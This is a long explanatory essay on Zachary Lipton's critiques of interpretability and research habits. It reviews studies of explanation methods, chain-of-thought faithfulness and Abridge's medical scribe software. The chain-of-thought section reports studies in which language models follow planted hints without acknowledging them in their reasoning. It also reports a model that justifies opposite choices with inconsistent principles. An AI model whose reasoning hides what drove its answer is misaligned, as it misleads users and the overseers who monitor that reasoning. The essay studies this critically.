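| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Linear imitation's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
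| BERT | Linear imitation's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. People who had seen that model's actual weights and tried out edits on it were still right only 54.5% of the time. This is better evidence for Lipton's argument than the worksheet study is against it, because this linear model was a realistic size.

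The explanations did differ in how much they helped with editing, though not always decisively. The linear model's weights increased the reduction in confidence from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level, but in their table of estimates it is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. The same is true of the imitation's weights without the word list. With the list added, the reduction was about 14 points greater than with no explanation, an effect that is beyond reasonable doubt. LIME and integrated gradients did not help in the test rounds, although integrated gradients had helped while the highlights were visible.

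A likely reason is that LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, while the word list describes what BERT tends to do across all reviews. People could apply that knowledge to a new review. The imitation disagrees with BERT on about one review in eight, so it would be a poor basis for explaining an individual decision. It was still the best guide for someone trying to change BERT's outputs, as an author of fake reviews would want to do.

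### Why a useful signal may not be proof

Attention weights did best in the main teacher-student comparison, but the group had found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that they can mislead people about what a model relies on. Other researchers had similar doubts. According to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), one can construct very different attention weights that lead to effectively the same prediction. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes text classifiers with over 97% accuracy whose attention patterns changed when the researchers retrained them. Some of the classifiers gave more weight than chance to text unrelated to the label.

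Both sets of results can be true, because a student only needs highlights that correlate with whatever drives the output. Suppose a lender's model rejects people largely because of their ethnicity, while its explanations highlight their neighborhoods. If ethnicity and neighborhood are closely related, a student that learns from the highlights will predict rejections more accurately. But an auditor who assumed the highlights showed the model's reasons would wrongly conclude that it ignores ethnicity.

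Simulation accuracy is also an average over many cases, but someone contesting a decision needs the explanation of that one decision to be right. The teacher-student experiments used models that nobody had an interest in disguising, whereas a company whose regulator inspects attention weights has a reason to make those weights look unproblematic. The teacher-student test meets Lipton's demand for a stated objective and evidence, but its objective is to help predict a model's outputs, and an explanation that does this may still be unsuitable for an audit.

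### Written reasoning in language models

Lipton's warning about plausible but wrong text explanations now applies to chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes before its answer. People read these steps to learn why the model gave its answer, and some developers monitor them for signs of misbehavior. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing.

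The most common test is to plant a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model's own previous response. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, which is good evidence that the hint influenced it. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They acknowledged hints about a previous answer only 35.5% of the time.

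The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. A second procedure, which relied partly on keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the main judge, a language model, gave 53.9%. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for the same model and suggests that more explicit hints partly explain the difference. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less.

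Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They tested small models whose reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. With one of these models, they drew 16 samples per question, and at least one sample mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases. More samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't much help someone who reads a single response that leaves out the hint.

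Another approach returns to simulation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to answer questions and explain their answers, for example whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

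normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. Unlike the machine students, these predictors see the explanation during the test. But the explanation can't simply reveal the answer, because it concerns a different patient, and the predictors know the original answer in both conditions.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the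 sexes reversed, it chose to swerve.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied a similar test to tools that read a model's internal activity, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. They looked for odd behavior in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. They then asked another language model to predict whether such edits would change the behavior. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The autoencoders' descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behavior but almost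 never connected them.

Even reasoning that affects the answer can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by having a model finish the problem many times from just before and just after that step. In one geometry solution, two steps began by raising a possible error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far from perfectly.

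Developers can also train models to write more faithful reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first one's answers to altered questions. The training improved the detection of planted hints by 35 points, but it improved the prediction of answers to more general variations by only 2. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, cautions that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

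## Criticism of hype and research habits, and the work at Abridge

Many of these experiments tested ideas that earlier papers had presented as settled. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who was then at Stanford University, argued that this was a problem across their field. They wrote the paper for a workshop that had asked for debate. It described four bad habits, and they suspected that all four were becoming more common.

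### Four habits

One habit is presenting speculation as explanation. Batch normalization, for example, is a popular technique that rescales the values passing between a network's layers during training. Researchers agree that it works but not on why. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those values during training. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the inventors never specified how to measure these changes, so the claim was too vague to check. Some research suggests that the explanation is wrong, but a later paper repeated it as "well-known".

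Researchers also fail to identify where an improvement comes from. Before training a network, they choose settings such as its size and how quickly it learns. A new design may perform better only because its inventors tuned these settings more carefully than anyone had for competing designs. When one group tuned several language models equally, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed several supposedly better ones. Ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the effect, can show which parts of a new method matter.

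Lipton and Steinhardt borrowed the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. Their main example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The paper showed by experiment that Adam worked well, but it also included a proof about how Adam behaves on convex problems, where any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so even a correct proof would have added little, and this one turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague told him that a draft needed more equations. The colleague was describing what reviewers reward, not recommending the practice.

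The last habit is misusing language. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called words that carry several meanings "suitcase words". Lipton and Steinhardt count "interpretability" among them, because two papers can appear to discuss the same question while using the word in different senses. Technical terms can also lose their meaning. The batch normalization paper used "covariate shift" for any change in a model's inputs, although the term properly applies only when the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. The paper became so influential that it was Google Scholar's first result for the term.

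Lipton and Steinhardt based these criticisms on a critical reading of selected papers. They did not measure a trend, and they labeled their belief that the habits were spreading as speculation. To avoid harming students, they chose examples mainly from established researchers and from their own work. Steinhardt had claimed, without running any experiment, that large numbers of irrelevant features help attackers fool a model, and Lipton had misused the term "generative model". Because they did not sample papers at random, the examples show that respected researchers do these things, but not how often.

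### Causes, remedies and objections

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes. Strong results may lead authors and reviewers to excuse weak arguments. The field had grown so fast that experienced reviewers were scarce, and newer reviewers may be more easily fooled by irrelevant theorems. Researchers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate, because press coverage can attract investors, as Lipton had seen when he worked with investors.

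They advise authors to ask what worked and why, not only how well it worked, and reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper reports a simple idea that works and two that failed, while another combines three ideas and gets the same improvement without finding out which mattered. The first paper is more useful, though reviewers may be more impressed by the second.

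Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts replied that a faster, messier process may produce more progress. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning for image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the results were so strong, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. High standards can also delay publication for years, as they do in economics. Lipton and Steinhardt accept these points but say their standards often require only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

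At least some of the habits persist in interpretability research. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues gave examples of plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which suggests that researchers still accept explanations without ruling out obvious alternatives. But the 2026 paper *Macro* separated the effect of machine-written edits from that of ordinary training, as Lipton and Steinhardt wanted authors to do. Neither example shows how common the habits are now.

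### Public commentary

Lipton made similar complaints to a wider audience on Approximately Correct, a blog he founded. In his 2017 post *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, he argued that public interest in AI had outpaced public knowledge of it, which created an opening for poor journalism and self-appointed experts. He had noticed while writing for KDnuggets that articles on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as other data science stories. When a reader accused him of exaggerating, he answered that misinformation far outweighed good coverage. He named a few good reporters, but his claim was speculation by the standard he later set, because he gave no count to support it.

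Lipton worried that talk of sentient machines was distracting people from discrimination by algorithms, job losses, and recommendation systems that maximize only clicks. All three have since become major public concerns. His dismissal of the Singularity, a predicted runaway acceleration of technology, as "quasi-religious" has held up less well. He had reason to object to vague claims. When one reader believed that technology was growing at a double-exponential rate, Lipton told him or her that technology "is not a quantity". But leading AI companies now plan for machines that outperform people at most tasks.

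In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Lipton responded with *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. He agreed that fake text was a risk, and had trained networks to write fake product reviews in 2015. But he considered GPT-2 good, ordinary research that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, so he saw no benefit in withholding it and no reason for the headlines. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had itself expected others to reproduce the model and wanted only to gain time for a discussion of publication rules. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start that discussion.

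He was largely right about withholding the model. Outside researchers reproduced it by that August, and OpenAI released the full version in November. He was wrong about its news value, since larger models of the same kind led to ChatGPT. At the time, the director of a communication research center at Northwestern University told him he might have lost perspective on how remarkable these systems had become. Abridge now uses OpenAI's models in its product.

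Lipton told Undark, in *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, that the discussion of interpretability had "gone completely off the rails". In 2022 he told Fortune that most explainable AI was "nonsense". Radiologists had complained to him that the explanations from their hospitals' imaging software made no sense or didn't contain the information they wanted.

These complaints are anecdotes, but a systematic comparison later that year supported them. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, researchers tested seven common types of saliency map on X-rays showing signs of ten conditions. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the problem. MIT News summarizes a Fortune article on another study, which concluded that explanations of individual decisions were unreliable or superficial.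 That conclusion is too broad for today's language models, though, because their written explanations helped predict their answers in tests by Mayne and colleagues.

Lipton has also warned that not every problem is a prediction problem. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a good example, because a hospital needs to know who would benefit from urgent care.

### From recording to medical note

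Readers can apply Lipton's standards to Abridge's product, which he helped build. He was an executive of the company when he co-wrote its two papers on evaluation, so he had a commercial interest in the product. It is also widely used. Advisory Board (2026) reported in February that Abridge had contracts with more than 150 health systems.

The software records a visit, and a speech recognition system produces a transcript. Language models then draft a note from the transcript and relevant parts of the patient's medical record. Another model checks each claim in the draft for support. If a claim fails, an automated system corrects it, deletes it or overrules the check. In one of the company's examples, a patient says that he takes Prozac, then corrects himself and says Lexapro. The draft has Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro. The clinician then reviews the note, edits it if necessary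 and enters it into the record.

A clinician can check a statement by highlighting it to see the relevant part of the transcript. Oberst, Liang and Lipton explain in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* that company auditors use the same tool, because checking one sentence would otherwise mean searching a long conversation they have never seen.

Checking an output against the transcript is quite different from explaining the model. Few users can tell whether a saliency map is right about what influenced an output, but a clinician who was present for the conversation can use the transcript to check whether the output is true to it. That check is just as useful if the model wrote the sentence for reasons unrelated to the passage the tool finds. In Lipton's terms, the tool has a clear objective and produces claims that someone can test and correct, although the company's papers don't report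 how often it finds the right passage. It also suggests an answer to his question about what doctors won't accept, since many evidently accept an opaque model if they can check its work.

With this method, a clinician can't highlight something that the note leaves out, and a wrong transcript may appear to confirm an error. In Oberst and colleagues' internal test, the transcripts had a word error rate of 12.7%, compared with 16.6% for Google's medical system. They captured 97.0% of medical terms, while Google's captured 96.4%.

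Errors may also be more common for some patients than for others. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, cite a 2020 study of five commercial speech recognition systems, which did not include Abridge. The systems' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Abridge checks its performance across groups of patients, but the results in its 2024 paper concern languages and accents.

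### The company's own tests

Abridge's main evidence on invented statements is its own August 2025 paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, by Lipton and three colleagues. They begin with careful definitions, grading each claim by how well the conversation supports it and, if it lacks direct support, by how much harm it could do. For example, if a doctor continues a patient's metformin and monitors blood sugar, mentioning diabetes in the note is a reasonable inference. If a patient reports chest pain, a note saying the patient denied it is a contradiction and potentially dangerous.

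Abridge trained the checking model on over 50,000 examples and tested it on an internal set of more than 10,000 realistic visits, which included claims altered to make them unsupported. The model caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%. Abridge describes this as GPT-4o missing six times as many.

The result leaves out how often the model flags correct claims. A checker that flagged everything would catch 100% of the errors. In a note with 100 correct claims, wrongly flagging 1% of them would send the correction system one false alarm, while flagging 10% would send it ten, and each could lead it to introduce an error. The company also gives no error rate for finished notes, which is what patients and doctors most need to know.

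Lipton's own criticisms apply here too. He and his co-authors credit the improvement to a purpose-built model with curated training data, but they report no ablation that would separate the effects of these from other differences, such as the instructions GPT-4o received. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then. Altered claims may be easier to catch than the mistakes that note-writing models make in practice, which is again the problem of distribution shift. Lipton and his co-authors admit that no safeguard is perfect, yet they also write that automated checks and clinician review together ensure factual accuracy, which their data don't establish.

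The earlier paper, from September 2024, describes stronger methods for comparing product versions. Before releasing an update, the company has clinicians compare notes from the old and new versions without knowing which version produced which note. Oberst and colleagues report an average user rating of 4.3 out of 5 for visits in English, based on tens of thousands of ratings. But ratings are optional, and they measure clinicians' satisfaction with the notes more than the notes' accuracy. More recently, Abridge announced a 25% relative improvement on part of its own quality test after adopting OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It gave no starting figure, so the score could have risen from 8% to 10% or from 72% to 90%.

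### The Wisconsin trial

The best outside evidence on Abridge is a randomized trial at the University of Wisconsin, published in *NEJM AI* in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, randomly assigned to three groups that received Abridge in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial. Those still waiting served as the comparison. This design separates the software's effects from changes that affect everyone, such as a busy winter, but only until week 13, when the last group received it.

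The two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfillment, both measured on scales from 1 to 5. According to Wolfe and Welsh, burnout fell by 0.44 points, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes this as a 20% reduction. Fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, with a *p*-value of 0.04. Because the trial had two main outcomes, the researchers set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for each, so the increase was not statistically significant.

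Practitioners also spent about 21 minutes less per day writing notes. This result changed little when Afshar and Baumann removed extreme values. Work outside normal hours initially appeared to fall by about 30 minutes a day, but without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer significant.

The participants had volunteered to try the software, and knowing whether they had it may have influenced their answers about burnout. More importantly, the trial did not have people check notes against recordings to measure how often the notes were wrong. A language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. An average doesn't show how many notes contain a dangerous mistake, and the model may have graded some notes incorrectly. Professional coders rated how well billing diagnoses matched the notes, giving AI-drafted notes an average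 of 6.87 out of 10 and human-written notes 5.94. However, practitioners chose when to use the software, so the two sets of visits may have differed, and a note can match the bill but still misreport the conversation.

The pilot phase shows why the system around a model needs testing as well. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that the share of diagnosis codes supported by the note fell from 79% to 35%. The fault lay in the hospital's note template, not the AI. The template had stopped including the diagnoses that clinicians entered, and accuracy recovered once a new template restored them.

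Abridge did not fund the trial, and the university bought its licenses. But Tina Shah of Abridge co-wrote the pilot paper, as did Michael Oberst, who co-wrote both company papers with Lipton. Neither co-wrote the final report, according to Syfrah, a clinical trials directory.

### Other studies

Other studies of Abridge are less rigorous. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), by Olson and colleagues, followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with the software, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for Abridge. Surveys at Mass General Brigham and Emory also found less burnout, but only 22% of the Mass General Brigham users and 11% of the Emory users answered the final survey, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking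 technology* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory* discloses that Mass General Brigham has invested in Abridge.

The less favorable results come from studies with comparison groups. Wolfe and Welsh describe one with 125 Abridge users and 478 other clinicians, in which users saved 1.8 minutes of note-writing per appointment but did not work less after hours. In an emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Abridge's notes were similar in quality to the scribes' for adults but worse for children. Results for one product may not apply to another. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial of two of Abridge's competitors, in which one cut note-writing time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference.

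*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful error rates, but it doesn't name the product, so its results may not apply to Abridge. In 2024, doctors at the University of California, Davis checked 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. They found invented content in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Tracing a note to its transcript can't reveal omissions, the most common problem. How much clinicians correct is uncertain, since the doctors changed nothing in 15% of the 960 notes for which the company supplied editing data.
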